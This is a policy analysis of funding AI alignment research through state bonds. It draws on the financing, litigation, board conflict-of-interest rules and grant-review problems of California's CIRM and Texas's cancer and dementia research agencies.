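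Taxable bonds would cost more, but the plan would still be workable. If the interest rate in the $1 billion example were 5 percent instead of 4, the yearly payment would be about $80 million and the total repaid would rise by about $133 million. An alignment agency that only made grants and expected no royalties would probably have less trouble with the rules for tax-exempt bonds than a medical one.

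### Whether research is worth borrowing for

States mostly borrow for things that last, such as bridges, dams and schools. People who drive over a bridge in 2045 benefit from it, so it seems fair for them to help pay. Supporters of research bonds make the same argument about discoveries. A treatment that reaches patients 15 years after the first grant will mostly help people who weren't paying taxes when the work began.

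Proposition 71's drafters postponed General Fund payments on the bonds for the first five years. That helped the state budget, but interest still builds up while payments are postponed. If a state added five years of interest at 4 percent to a $1 billion debt, it would owe about $1.22 billion before making its first payment.

Critics reply that most research spending is ordinary current spending. The Pacific Research Institute's *California’s FY2025-26 Budget Failed to Address the State’s Long-term Financial Risks* objects to borrowing for such spending in a $10 billion climate bond from 2024, which included $200 million for nature education and park maintenance. The institute, a free-market think tank, compares this borrowing to a family putting a vacation it can't afford on a credit card. A research bond mostly pays for salaries and supplies, which are also used up within a year or two.

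The objection is stronger for AI than for medicine, because alignment techniques can go out of date quickly and computing hardware doesn't last much longer. The state would be paying for a 2029 grant until about 2049. Trained researchers and basic theory are better candidates for long-term borrowing, because both can remain useful after the models they were first used to study are obsolete. If the research did help to prevent a catastrophe, people in 2049 would have benefited more from it than from any bridge, but nobody can say in advance how likely this is.

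A state can protect research from yearly budget fights without issuing bonds, although this protection is the other common argument for them. Under Proposition 71, neither the legislature nor the governor can transfer CIRM's money to another purpose, but that rule comes from the wording of the state constitution. A state could write the same protection for cash, as Texas did for its dementia fund, DPRIT. Texas Policy Research's *Does the Proposition 14 Challenge Hold Up?* objects that the fund's spending sits outside both the appropriations process and the state's spending limit. In a recession, legislators would have to cut something else, even if they thought the research mattered less.

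That leaves speed as the best reason to borrow for AI research, provided the money arrives early. Few legislatures would take $1 billion out of one year's budget for a new field, but a bond could supply it without immediate cuts elsewhere.

### Proposition 71 in court

CIRM waited 30 months before it could sell its bonds freely. The dates below come mostly from the California Court of Appeal's 2007 decision in *California Family Bioethics Council v. California Institute for Regenerative Medicine* and from agency announcements and news reports of the time.

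| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2, 2004 | Voters approve Proposition 71 |
| April 6, 2005 | Two taxpayer groups sue in Alameda County |
| July 8, 2005 | The California Family Bioethics Council files a second lawsuit, after a state committee has authorized the bonds |
| April 4, 2006 | The state treasurer authorizes stopgap notes |
| April 2006 | CIRM funds its first 16 grants |
| May 12, 2006 | The trial court enters judgment for the state |
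| February 26, 2007 | The Court of Appeal upholds the judgment |
| May 16, 2007 | The California Supreme Court declines to hear the case |

The plaintiffs argued that CIRM's board was outside the state's control, that the measure covered more than one subject and that the ballot materials had misled voters. They also objected to the conflict-of-interest rules. They lost on every point, and the appeals judges had "no hesitation" in ruling against them.

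The state couldn't sell the bonds while the lawsuits were pending, because investors are reluctant to buy a bond that a judge might later declare void. The plaintiffs could therefore stop the sales without a strong case or a court order. The Court of Appeal acknowledged that the litigation had held up the program for more than two years. Dana Cody, a lawyer for the taxpayer groups, said that some of her organization's aims had been met even if CIRM eventually won, according to The Scientist's *California stem cell program is legal*.

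#### Getting by on stopgap money

To start work before the lawsuits ended, CIRM's chairman, Robert Klein, planned to use bond anticipation notes, which are short-term loans that the state repays once it sells the bonds. If the state lost in court, it might never sell the bonds or repay the notes. BioEdge's *Mired in lawsuits, Proposition 71 slows to a crawl* reported that Klein planned to raise $45 million and hoped philanthropic buyers would treat the notes as donations if they weren't repaid.

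In April 2006 six private foundations agreed to provide the first $14 million through bond anticipation notes, according to California Healthline's *Bond Anticipation Notes Approved for Stem Cell Institute*. The notes paid for the start of 16 training grants worth a total of $38.9 million. The grants supported 169 research fellows, according to CIRM's *Court Upholds Constitutionality of Stem Cell Program*. So the first money reached universities about 17 months after the vote, and it paid for training young scientists rather than the large research projects the campaign had promised.

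Daily Bruin (2007) reported that the governor had then authorized a larger loan of $150 million, which let CIRM issue more grants early that year. When the case ended in May, CIRM had approved more than $158 million in grants but had paid out little of it. BioWorld reported that the state could now sell $250 million of bonds, although much of the money would repay the loans.

Private foundations and a friendly governor therefore did a lot to keep CIRM going. An AI agency might find similar private support, since a few large donors to AI safety could easily buy $14 million of notes. But those donors could also fund researchers directly. The notes would be worth buying mainly if the donors wanted a permanent public agency or expected the later bond money to be much larger than their own.

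SB 895's foundation would face a similar gap. State officials told the Senate Appropriations Committee that the foundation would probably need a loan from the General Fund to hire staff before any bonds were sold. A lawsuit could make the loan last much longer than planned. But California law lets public agencies ask a court to confirm that their bonds are valid, so the state could bring that case soon after the vote instead of waiting for an opponent to sue.

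### When the money runs out

CIRM's first $3 billion lasted 15 years instead of the planned ten, partly because few groups were doing stem cell research at the start. By 2019 the agency had $33 million left and $88 million in pending requests, according to Hou's *Stem Cell Funding Agency CIRM Is Nearly Out of Funds*.

CIRM began losing staff before its money ran out. It lost about half its employees in the years leading up to the 2020 vote, according to Capitol Weekly's *Life or death choices ahead for California Institute for Regenerative Medicine*. In 2023 it was still rebuilding, with 56 employees. People who can run a grant program can find other jobs, and they have little reason to wait for an election that might close their agency. That risk was real, since CIRM's supporters won with only 51 percent of the vote.

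CIRM will face the same problem again. On September 30, 2025, it had $3.6 billion that it hadn't yet committed to any grant, according to Lewis. How long this lasts depends on how fast the agency spends:

- At the $662 million budgeted for 2026–27, the money would run out in about 2031.
- At the $308 million that CIRM actually committed in 2024–25, it would last until about 2037.

The earlier date is closer to CIRM's current plans, but the agency doesn't always spend what it budgets. In 2024–25 its commitments were a third below budget.

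Capitol Weekly identified 2028 and 2032 as the best years for another vote, because presidential elections bring out more voters inclined to approve large bonds. It also warned that an agency that waited until 2032 and lost would have almost no time to try again. At its budgeted rate of spending, CIRM would have run out of money by 2032.

A deadline like this can distort research priorities. Capitol Weekly noted that CIRM could move more money into late-stage trials, hoping for a treatment that voters would find compelling. An alignment agency facing its own renewal vote would be tempted to fund dramatic demonstrations of AI misbehavior over slower theoretical work. Some of those demonstrations might be valuable, but winning the vote would be a poor reason to fund them.

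### Paying without a bond

#### Cash set aside in advance

Texas planned to give DPRIT $3 billion that the state already had. A bond for the same amount, at 4 percent interest over 20 years, would have cost about $4.4 billion to repay. Using cash saves less than the $1.4 billion difference, because the state gives up other uses of the money, including earning interest on it.

Funding DPRIT with cash instead of bonds hasn't brought the money any sooner. The election contest described earlier has kept its fund frozen for more than a year, even though the state had no bond investors to reassure. The plaintiffs, by then two voters, claimed that the state had used voting machines without proper certification. Bloomberg Law's *Texas $3 Billion Dementia Research Fund Survives Voter Challenge* (2026) reported that a judge dismissed the case after the state argued that the plaintiffs had no injury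 that other voters didn't share. The judge also refused to block certification of the vote, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The Alzheimer's Association and the American Heart Association later filed a brief defending the fund, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *Organizations Unite to Defend Texas Dementia Research Initiative* (2026).

In both states, a handful of opponents held up billions of dollars with lawsuits they went on to lose. The litigation scared off investors in CIRM's case and triggered an automatic freeze in DPRIT's. Anyone drafting an AI measure should probably worry more about such lawsuits than about the interest rate.

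DPRIT's rules contain another condition that would be awkward for AI safety grants. Under the constitutional text published by Counsel Stack, a recipient must have its own money equal to half the grant before receiving it. A large university can usually meet this requirement. An alignment nonprofit with a $2 million grant would need another $1 million, most likely from the same few philanthropists or from an AI company. The public money was supposed to reduce its dependence on those funders.

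#### Yearly appropriations

The legislature could also fund alignment research through the ordinary state budget. That would require no statewide vote or interest payments, and it could be much faster. California's fiscal year begins in July, so money in the 2027 budget could be available eight months before the statewide vote on SB 895.

The drawback is that legislators decide on the funding again every year. A laboratory can't easily promise a doctoral student four years of support from a fund that might disappear after one. CIRM's directors have in the past decided against asking the legislature for money, because legislators would have their own ideas about the agency's priorities. For AI, legislators might face pressure from large companies with offices in their districts. Still, an uncertain $50 million in 2027 could be worth more to the field than a secure $500 million in 2030 if the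 important research has to happen before then.

#### Fees on AI companies

The withdrawn initiative for a California AI Safety Commission would have charged the companies themselves. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, companies would have paid a registration fee based on their revenue in California, then a yearly assessment of up to 0.5 percent of that revenue. In some cases the assessment would have been based on their AI research spending in the state instead. The commission could also have borrowed up to $10 million from the General Fund to get started, and would have repaid it with interest within three years of the first assessments.

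The fee would have covered the commission's costs of tens of millions of dollars a year, but a similar fee could pay for research. At the maximum rate, companies would need about $15 billion in combined California revenue for the fee to cover the $74 million yearly payment on a $1 billion bond.

A company that dislikes a result can withhold a donation but not a compulsory fee, so research funded by the fee could still be independent if companies had no say over the grants. The amount raised would still rise and fall with their sales, and a crash in the AI industry would shrink the budget just as it would shrink private donations. Companies would also have a strong reason to fight the fee in court or move some of their work elsewhere. A bond repaid from general taxes avoids most of that opposition, but it charges taxpayers for a problem that the companies helped create.

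### Bond timing and AI forecasts

SB 895 goes to voters on March 7, 2028. If it passes and nobody sues, the state might authorize bonds by the end of that year, since the committee for Proposition 71 did so within about eight months. If the new foundation instead repeated CIRM's experience, it would make its first small grants in August 2029 and wait until September 2030 to sell bonds freely. Researchers would then need a year or more to produce results. SB 895 doesn't guarantee any money for AI, and a separate alignment bond, which nobody has drafted yet, could easily take longer.

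The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If so, that AI will exist before Californians vote. Grants in 2029 could still pay for people to check alignment research done by AI, or for the computing power that research needs. But they would come too late to influence how companies built the first such systems, and alignment research may matter most at that stage.

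Somewhat slower forecasts don't make a bond much more useful. Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026) that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. If the 2028 date is right, the bond money would still arrive too late or barely in time. If the 2031 date is right, a foundation that avoided lawsuits would have two or three years to work with, and a foundation with CIRM's delays would have about one year. A bond would give the field the long, steady support that CIRM gave stem cell scientists only if superhuman AI is still a decade away.

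These forecasts are uncertain and can change fast. Before the November update, even the AI Futures forecaster with the earliest date put the chance of AI replacing top researchers before 2029 at only 50%. The group has since moved its forecast a long way and could later move it back. A government-imposed slowdown would also give a bond more time to be useful. Dismissing a 20-year funding program because of one forecast would be a mistake, but making a 2028 bond the only plan would be a worse one. A state that takes the early dates seriously would have to pay for its first grants out of the 2027 budget.

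## Who sits on the board and how conflicts of interest are handled

CIRM's board, the Independent Citizens' Oversight Committee, decides who gets its money, and most of the seats belong to people with a stake in those decisions. Proposition 71's drafters did this deliberately, because the Californians who knew most about stem cell research worked at the places that would be applying for grants.

CIRM's board has a built-in conflict of interest, because members who decide on public money, or their employers, could gain from the decision. CIRM has relied mainly on recusal, in which members with a conflict withdraw from the decision. An alignment agency would have the same problem in a much smaller field.

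### The 29 seats

The board's lawyer, Harrison (2013), in *Institute of Medicine Committee Report on CIRM*, set out the seats as Proposition 71 created them.

| Who fills the seats | Who the members must be | Seats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chancellors of the five University of California campuses with medical schools | Executives of those campuses | 5 |
| Governor, lieutenant governor, treasurer and controller | Executives of other California universities | 4 |
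| The same four officials | Executives of nonprofit research institutes | 4 |
| The same four officials | Executives of life science companies | 4 |
| The same four officials | Disease advocates | 8 |
| Leaders of the two houses of the legislature | Advocates for mental health and HIV/AIDS | 2 |
| The board, from the four officials' nominees | Chair and vice chair | 2 |

Universities and research institutes hold 13 seats on CIRM's board, and disease advocates hold ten. The chair and vice chair must also qualify as disease advocates, according to the Institute of Medicine's *CIRM's Governance Structure* (2013). The law required only the company executives to be somewhat independent of the funding. When they joined the board, their companies could not be doing stem cell research or have applied for a CIRM grant.

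Members can serve up to two terms of six or eight years each. Robert Klein, who led the drafting of Proposition 71, wrote such specific qualifications for the chair that the four officials nominated only him. Klein also wrote Proposition 14, the 2020 renewal, which enlarged the board to 35 seats. David Jensen, a retired journalist, noted in the California Stem Cell Report's *California's $12 Billion Stem Cell Agency and Fresh Ruckus over Conflicts* (2021) that the larger board made conflicts more likely.

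### What the law forbids

Two California laws matter most for board conflicts of interest. The Political Reform Act requires board members to disclose their finances every year and to stay out of any government decision in which they have a financial interest. Section 1090 of the Government Code, which covers contracts, including grants, is much stricter. It bars the whole board from considering a contract if even one member has a financial interest in it.

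Under section 1090 alone, CIRM's board could not have funded Stanford or any University of California campus with an executive on the board. Proposition 71 therefore lets the board vote on a grant to a member's institution as long as that member takes no part in the decision and doesn't try to influence it. Another clause lets disease advocates support research on an illness that they or their relatives have.

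The lawsuits that delayed CIRM's bonds included a challenge to this arrangement. The Court of Appeal decided that "specific and limited" conflicts were necessary to get people with the right expertise onto the board. It pointed out that more than 90 state boards, such as one for milk producers, have members from the industry concerned. The comparison is imperfect because dairy farmers on a marketing board mostly want the same things, while Stanford and UCLA compete for grants. That competition could lead their representatives to check each other or to trade favors.

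CIRM put a lot of work into recusal. Before each meeting, staff sent members a list of the applicants and their collaborators, and members marked the ones in which they had a financial interest. Staff compared the answers with the members' financial disclosures and gave each member a list of applications to avoid. The board saw application numbers instead of names, and staff skipped anyone with a conflict during roll calls. According to Harrison, each member had more than 200 potential conflicts to check in some rounds. The State Controller reviewed the system in 2008 and found that CIRM was following its rules.

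The application numbers probably hid applicants' identities less well than CIRM intended. A member who had to avoid application 14 could guess that it came from a colleague, and so could everyone else once CIRM's lawyers announced the recusal at the meeting.

### What recusal leaves open

Recusal works best when it's rare. When the Little Hoover Commission, California's independent oversight agency, reviewed CIRM in 2009, Stanford law professor Michael Klausner told it that board members with conflicts could be useful, but that frequent recusals were a sign of a badly designed board.

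Conflicts of interest were routine at CIRM. The Little Hoover Commission's *Stem Cell Research* (2009) describes a two-day meeting at which all but six board members had a conflict on at least one application. When the board awarded $271 million for new laboratories, only seven of its 29 members could make the final decision.

Board members who can't vote on their own institutions' grants can still vote on everyone else's, and they might be lenient toward an application from a colleague's institution if that colleague will soon vote on theirs. The Commission worried about this kind of vote trading but didn't show that it happened. Showing it would have been difficult because CIRM's minutes didn't record how individual members voted.

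Some members also tried to influence decisions before the final vote, so making them abstain from it would not have solved the problem. In 2007 CIRM disqualified ten applications because board members had written letters of support for projects at their own institutions. CIRM's interim president called these violations inadvertent. Another member, who ran a research institute, wrote a seven-page letter urging the board to fund one of the institute's projects after reviewers had advised against it, and the state's ethics agency later reprimanded that member.

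A larger gap is that board members didn't have to recuse themselves from setting priorities. Before CIRM invites applications, its board approves a "concept plan" that describes a new program and sets its budget. Members could vote on these plans even when their own institutions were likely to apply.

In 2009, the board approved a program to recruit star scientists to California. The California Stem Cell Report found that all nine grants, worth $47 million, went to institutions with a past or present board member. The members could not vote on grants to their own institutions, but they had all voted to create the program. Similarly, no member had to sit out the vote on the concept plan for a $40 million round for genomics centers, but only seven could vote when the board chose a winner two years later. They voted six to one for a group led by Stanford.

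For a university executive, the vote to create a program is probably more valuable than the votes that follow. A program for hiring professors benefits large universities in general, so an executive who helps create one can abstain from the later votes without giving up that benefit. Klein could have closed this gap in Proposition 14 but instead wrote it into law, by excluding strategic plans, concept plans and research budgets from the decisions that count as conflicts of interest.

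### Two reviews and a partial reform

The Little Hoover Commission reviewed CIRM at the request of two state senators and approved its report by 8 votes to 1. The commission praised CIRM for distributing money quickly and considered its grant review defensible, but found that the board was too large and had too few independent members.

One proposal would have given CIRM a board of 15: five patient advocates, four people from universities and research institutes, two from biotechnology companies, and four scientists and business leaders with no ties to CIRM's grantees. Universities and institutes would have held 27 percent of the seats, down from 45 percent. The governor would have appointed 11 of the 15 members, with confirmation by the state Senate.

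CIRM replied that the proposals would slow its progress toward cures, in a statement Jensen reprinted in the California Stem Cell Report as *CIRM News Release on Little Hoover Commission Report* (2009). Another objection, in the board's meeting papers (CIRM, 2009), was that giving the governor so much power would threaten the agency's independence. That was a reasonable worry in a controversial field, but it doesn't explain why grantees needed so many board seats.

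CIRM adopted only a few of the proposals, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Introduction and Context* (2013). It agreed to record individual votes and recusals in its minutes, for example. The legislature lifted CIRM's limit of 50 employees in 2010 but didn't change who sat on the board.

#### The Institute of Medicine's findings

CIRM requested the Institute of Medicine's review, which cost $700,000. Jensen wrote that CIRM's directors expected the review to help them win a later vote on more funding. None of the 13 people the Institute chose for the review committee worked at a California institution.

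The committee reported in December 2012. It admired much of CIRM's work but concluded that "far too many" board members represented organizations that received or benefited from CIRM's money (quoted in California Stem Cell Report, 2012). It thought the structure had protected CIRM from political pressure but left nobody independent to oversee the agency. *Stem Cell Agency Board Criticized For Conflicts Of Interest*, a news report posted by Consumer Watchdog, quotes the committee's chair, former Princeton president Harold Shapiro: "They make proposals to themselves, essentially, regarding what should be funded."

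The Institute of Medicine recommended several changes:

- Most board members should have no personal or professional stake in CIRM's work, and no institution should have a guaranteed seat.
- Board members should leave the working groups, including the one that reviews grant applications. Other disease advocates should take the places of those who left.
- CIRM's president and a senior scientist should choose the grants. The board would vote on the whole list and could no longer approve or promote individual applications.
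- Conflict rules should cover personal interests, such as having a relative with a particular disease, as well as financial ones.

The committee found no misconduct by board members, but it hadn't looked for any. It treated a conflict of interest as a source of bias, which people may not notice in themselves even when they are trying to be fair. If that's right, clean audits are only partly reassuring.

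#### What CIRM changed in 2013

Seven weeks after the report, CIRM's board agreed in principle that its 13 members from universities and research institutes would stop voting on any grants, at first for a one-year trial. Disease advocates in the grant review group could still discuss applications but would no longer vote on individual ones. The California State Controller's Office's *Comparison of the Institute of Medicine, Moss Adams Performance Audit* lists these changes alongside the recommendations. It also shows that CIRM refused to separate oversight from daily management or to count a personal interest in a disease as a conflict.

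CIRM's chair, Jonathan Thomas, said that changing the board's membership through the legislature or another ballot measure would take too long. In an email to Thomas, Shapiro called the changes "very thoughtful and significant." But he told the Sacramento Bee that there was "a gap" between the recommendations and CIRM's response, and that he wished CIRM had moved closer, according to California Healthline's *IOM Official Says CIRM's Plan To Reduce Conflicts of Interest Falls Short*.

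The 13 members kept their seats and could still discuss a grant before abstaining, according to a news article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project. They also continued to vote on concept plans.

The reform gave more power to disease advocates, whose impartiality the Institute of Medicine had also questioned. Advocates held 12 of the 16 seats that kept a vote on grants, including those of the chair and vice chair, who also had to qualify as advocates. An advocate for Parkinson's research may have no money at stake and still prefer an average Parkinson's project to an excellent one on another disease.

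### What the 80 percent figure shows

Critics of CIRM often cite the share of its money that has gone to institutions linked to board members. The Little Hoover Commission put the share at more than 80 percent in 2009. Jensen calculated 92 percent in 2012 and 79 percent in 2020, when linked institutions had received $2.1 billion of the $2.7 billion awarded. The share fell as CIRM began funding more kinds of grantees.

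The figure is about right, but it is weak evidence of favoritism. Proposition 71 gave seats to California's main medical research centers, and any competent funder would have given them most of the money. The Little Hoover Commission thought a board with no ties to these institutions would very likely have funded the same ones. Jensen's count also includes any institution with a past or present link to the board, so the list of linked institutions grows whenever a new one gets a seat, even if the board treats everyone fairly.

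A better test would compare applications that reviewers had rated equally. CIRM's reviewers sorted applications into three tiers, and the board had the most discretion in the middle one. By April 2009 CIRM had approved 295 grants, and the board had departed from the reviewers' advice 56 times, mostly to fund extra applications from the middle tier.

Suppose the board funded 50 middle-tier applications and 40 of them came from linked institutions. That share, again 80 percent, would be suspicious only if linked institutions had submitted a much smaller share of the applications in that tier. To check this, a researcher would need to know which institutions were turned down, but CIRM named only the successful applicants.

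Tracking institutions as they gained or lost a board seat would also help test for favoritism. Five University of California campuses have permanent seats, but the four state officials can give the other eight academic seats to different universities and institutes. If an institution's success rate rose when its president joined the board and fell when the president left, while the scores reviewers gave its applications stayed the same, that would be evidence of favoritism.

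Neither test would detect bias in the design of programs. To look for that, one could compare how CIRM divided its money among buildings, recruitment, university research and companies with how a similar agency with no grantees on its board divided its own. CPRIT in Texas would be an obvious choice, although cancer research and stem cell research have different needs.

Nobody seems to have published any of these comparisons. For now, the 80 percent figure supports the weaker complaint that the main recipients of the money had a lot of influence over how CIRM spent it. That influence can damage public trust even if every grant was deserved.

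### The case for having insiders

Harrison explained that Proposition 71's drafters wanted people who had run large research institutions, taken treatments through regulatory approval or spoken for patients. Alan Trounson, CIRM's president at the time of the Little Hoover review, argued that a large and varied board was also harder for any one group to capture. Trounson had run Australia's national stem cell agency, which had only seven directors. The directors pushed to turn it into a private company within ten years. In 2008 the agency collapsed, the chief executive was fired and the whole board resigned.

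CIRM's board members also took their work seriously. The Little Hoover Commission observed long and assertive debates, although experts had told it that people on large boards tend to leave the work to others. One meeting went on for more than five hours, until too few members remained for the board to legally vote.

In *Major Changes Accepted at California Stem Cell Program*, Reed, a patient advocate whose son is paralyzed, objected to excluding advocates from decisions after they had spent nearly a year collecting signatures for Proposition 71. Reed also asked where the money should go if not to the places where the researchers are. Jeanne Loring, a stem cell scientist, wrote to the board that advocates had taught her about the diseases she studied.

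Advisers who don't vote could give a board most of this knowledge, though urgency is harder to get from them. A board member with a paralyzed son will object to a six-month delay that a disinterested accountant might accept. But Reed's question about where the money should go answers only the charge that the grants went to the wrong places, and the recipients didn't need to run the competition as well.

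A scientist who gives up research can bring expertise to the board without competing for its grants, but few in mid-career would do that for a board seat. In 2021 the neuroscientist Lawrence Goldstein became CIRM's first board member to have personally received its grants. His awards totaled about $22 million, but he had closed his laboratory and could not apply for more. Aaron Levine, who had served on the Institute of Medicine's committee, called him "in many ways, an inspired choice" but thought the appointment would prolong CIRM's problem with perceived conflicts.

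### The rules in Texas and in SB 895

CPRIT keeps its grantees off the board. In August 2012 the Institute of Medicine compared CIRM with research agencies in four other states:

| State program | Board members from institutions receiving its grants |
| --- | --- |
| California (CIRM) | 14 of 28 |
| Maryland | 7 of 15 |
| New York | 4 of 9 |
| Connecticut | 3 of 12 |
| Texas (CPRIT) | 0 of 11 |

Since the legislature's 2013 overhaul, CPRIT's board has had nine members. The governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the Texas House each appoint three, and state law excludes anyone who works for or helps manage a grantee. Keeping grantees off the board doesn't guarantee good decisions, since CPRIT also had none on its board in 2012, the year of its grant scandal.

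California has not followed Texas. Proposition 38 limits its competitive grants to institutions with a seat on the grant council. SB 895, the broader science bond on the 2028 ballot, is less extreme but still close to CIRM's design.

SB 895 creates a 15-member council. The governor appoints nine members, including a graduate student, a postdoctoral researcher and someone with a background in research policy. Legislative leaders choose a health care provider and an environmental advocate. The other four represent the University of California, California State University, the state's private colleges and the California Council on Science and Technology. At least five members will therefore probably have ties to universities that can apply for the money. The governor could add more, because the law expressly allows people who work for research institutes and life science companies to serve.

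SB 895 exempts the council from section 1090 in much the same way as Proposition 71 did for CIRM. A member with a financial interest in a grant, loan or contract must stay out of the decision, but the other members can still make it. If five members withdraw, six of the remaining ten make a quorum. Under the conflict rules, adopting standards does not count as a "decision", and the recusal clause mentions only grants, loans and contracts. Members could therefore help set research priorities that favor their own universities, unless the Political Reform Act or the council's regulations stopped them.

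The council also takes part in the foundation's overall management, although the Institute of Medicine had advised CIRM's board to leave management to the staff. Council members serve four-year terms, shorter than those of CIRM's board members, as the Little Hoover Commission had wanted. The Commission also wanted the Senate to confirm the governor's appointees, which SB 895 doesn't require. The governor also appoints the foundation's director and, for the first two years, the council's chair.

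### A board for alignment research

The conflict-of-interest rules for medical research mainly cover who receives the money. But in alignment research, the company whose model a grantee studies may have more at stake than the grantee.

Suppose a board is considering a $2 million grant to a university to test whether a company's models deceive their users. A board member who owns shares in the company would gain nothing from the grant, but a damning result could reduce the company's value by far more than $2 million. Section 1090 might not apply, because the member has no obvious interest in the contract between the state and the university. The Political Reform Act covers a wider range of decisions, but it would be hard to show in advance that one grant would affect a share price. An alignment agency would need its own rules for cases like this.

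| Possible board member | Source of the conflict | Suggested rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee of an AI company | The research may embarrass the employer or help its products | No seat |
| Former employee or investor who still owns shares | The research may affect the share price | Sell the shares before joining |
| Professor with company funding, free computing power or special access to models | The company could withdraw its support | End the arrangement, or advise without a vote |
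| Employee of a laboratory or nonprofit that wants state grants | The employer may win money | No seat while the employer can apply |
| Grantee of one of the field's main philanthropies | The funder may influence the member's priorities | Disclose the funding and limit such members to a minority |
| Researcher known for one technical approach | The member may favor that approach, as a disease advocate favors a disease | Disclose it and stay out of votes on programs for that approach |

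The rule on shares has a precedent at CIRM, which bars its staff from holding an interest in any company that spends more than 5 percent of its research budget on stem cells. A similar rule for AI would cover big technology companies as well as specialist AI developers. It would need an exception for diversified funds, or almost anyone with a retirement account would have to turn down the job.

Excluding everyone with philanthropic funding would probably be a mistake. Coefficient Giving funds so much AI safety work that a ban would exclude much of the field outside the companies. Its grantees also have less reason to protect an AI company than that company's employees do. However, much of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, so it would be reasonable to treat its grantees like people with company funding.

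#### Whether the field is big enough

A board of 15 with an independent majority needs eight people without these ties, and a board of nine needs only five. The agency should be able to find them if the board doesn't try to do the scientific reviewers' work. A board sets a budget, hires a director and checks whether staff follow the rules. Much of that requires experience running research more than knowledge of the latest alignment techniques. Retired scientists, statisticians, computer security experts and accident investigators could do it well. Some would also be less committed to the field's current favorite ideas.

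An AI agency will find it harder than CIRM did to recruit experts without conflicts of interest. CIRM chose its scientific reviewers from outside California, where they could not receive its grants. This would help an AI agency less, because professors in Toronto or London may have contracts with the same companies as professors at Berkeley.

If there aren't enough independent experts, the agency could put experts with company ties on a nonvoting advisory panel and publish both their advice and their ties. They would still have influence, perhaps a lot if nobody on the board understood the subject well enough to disagree. The board should therefore include at least two or three people who can follow a technical argument, even if the agency has to wait for them to sell their shares or end a contract.

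Recusal should also cover program design. For example, a professor whose laboratory studies the inner workings of neural networks should not vote on whether to spend $50 million on that topic. CIRM's experience suggests that a board full of specialists would soon have too few members eligible to vote, so specialists should be a minority from the start.

Companies could also try to influence whoever appoints the board. Under SB 895 that would mostly be California's governor, and large AI companies have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the governor. CPRIT's split appointments and ban on grantees serving on the board look like a better starting point for an AI agency, if the law also excludes employees and shareholders of the companies whose models the grantees study.

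Such strict rules would be expensive for board members. SB 895 only reimburses its council members' expenses, which may be acceptable for a university official who already has a salary. An AI researcher who must sell shares and turn down company contracts gives up much more. An alignment agency would probably have to pay its board members or recruit mostly from people near the end of their careers.

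## How grants are chosen and what happens when review is bypassed

A board without conflicts of interest still needs advice on which proposals are good, so CIRM and CPRIT both recruit scientists from other states to review them. The scientists only advise, so each agency also needs rules for when its leaders may ignore the advice. CIRM's board can overrule a score in a public vote. CPRIT's leaders approved grants that no scientist had scored, and the resulting scandal stopped new grants for most of a year.

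### An application's route through CIRM

CIRM's staff first check that an application meets the program's requirements. Eligible applications go to a review panel called the Grants Working Group. The panel has up to 15 scientists from outside California, seven patient advocates or nurses from CIRM's board, and the board's chair (Sambrano, 2025, *Review Process for Proposed Concepts*). CIRM picks the scientists for each round from a pool of 250 to 300, so a round for clinical trials gets more clinicians and manufacturing experts than a round for basic biology.

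Under state law, as reproduced by FindLaw, only the scientists score applications for merit. Each usually takes six to ten applications. Scores run from 1 to 100, and a score of 85 or more means the application deserves funding. Under the California Code of Regulations (title 17, section 100003), scientists with a conflict of interest must leave the room during the discussion, although CIRM's president can make an exception for someone with rare expertise.

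CIRM's staff then add their own recommendation, and a subcommittee of the board votes in public. The staff normally follow the panel, but they can disagree if, for example, the budget won't cover every good application. Suppose three applications score 90, 89 and 87, and there is money for two. If the first two are for the same disease and CIRM already funds five similar projects, the board might reasonably fund the first and third.

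CIRM's *Our Review Process* lists what the board may consider besides the score: available money, the mix of existing grants, the program's priorities and "strategic considerations." Strategic considerations could justify almost any decision. The main protection against abuse is that board members see the score before they vote, and CIRM publishes an anonymous summary of the review.

CIRM also has a rule for split panels. If at least 35 percent of the panel (six scientists on a full panel of 15) gives an application a fundable score but the panel as a whole doesn't recommend it, the staff must write an assessment for the board.

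Rejected applicants can write to the board, speak at its meeting or apply again in a later round. In CIRM's early years, some complained that reviewers had made factual errors and that there was no formal appeal to correct them. The stem cell scientist Jeanne Loring told Consumer Watchdog, in *Stem Cell Grant Review Upsets Some Applicants*, that a rejected applicant had "no recourse." Applicants now receive the staff's recommendation with their review results, so they can respond before the board votes. But a public meeting is a poor place to correct a technical error, and it probably favors applicants who speak well or bring patients with them.

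### The Texas crisis of 2012

When CPRIT began, its chief scientific officer, Alfred Gilman, and the head of its council of scientific reviewers, Phillip Sharp, were both Nobel laureates. They fell out with the agency's leaders over a $20 million grant that CPRIT approved without a scientific review. The grant was for a Houston incubator meant to turn cancer research into commercial drugs, and much of the work would take place at an institute within MD Anderson Cancer Center.

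Gilman announced his resignation in May 2012 and left in October. Sharp and dozens of other reviewers also quit. CPRIT could replace its managers fairly easily, but its scores had value only if respected scientists from outside Texas were willing to provide them.

In November an internal audit uncovered another case. CPRIT had given $11 million to Peloton Therapeutics, a Dallas company, without reviewing its proposal (Associated Press, 2012). The 2010 award was one of the agency's first. CPRIT's executive director resigned the next month. By the end of January, prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation, the state's leaders had called for a freeze on new grants, and both houses of the legislature had proposed budgets with no money for CPRIT (The Texas Tribune, 2013).

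#### What the state auditors found

The Texas State Auditor's Office, in *An Audit Report on Grant Management* (2013), identified three awards with serious problems.

| Recipient | Award | Review | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical Trials Network of Texas (CTNeT) | $25.2 million | A poor score, and no record that the scientific council recommended it | Ran out of money in December 2012 |
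| Houston incubator | $20.0 million | No scientific, due diligence or intellectual property review | CPRIT withdrew the award in May 2012 |
| Peloton Therapeutics | $11.0 million | No scientific, commercial, due diligence or intellectual property review | The company developed a successful drug |

CPRIT's executive director had recommended all three grants without the reviewers' endorsement, as The Texas Tribune also reported. The grants totaled less than 2 percent of the $3 billion voters had authorized.

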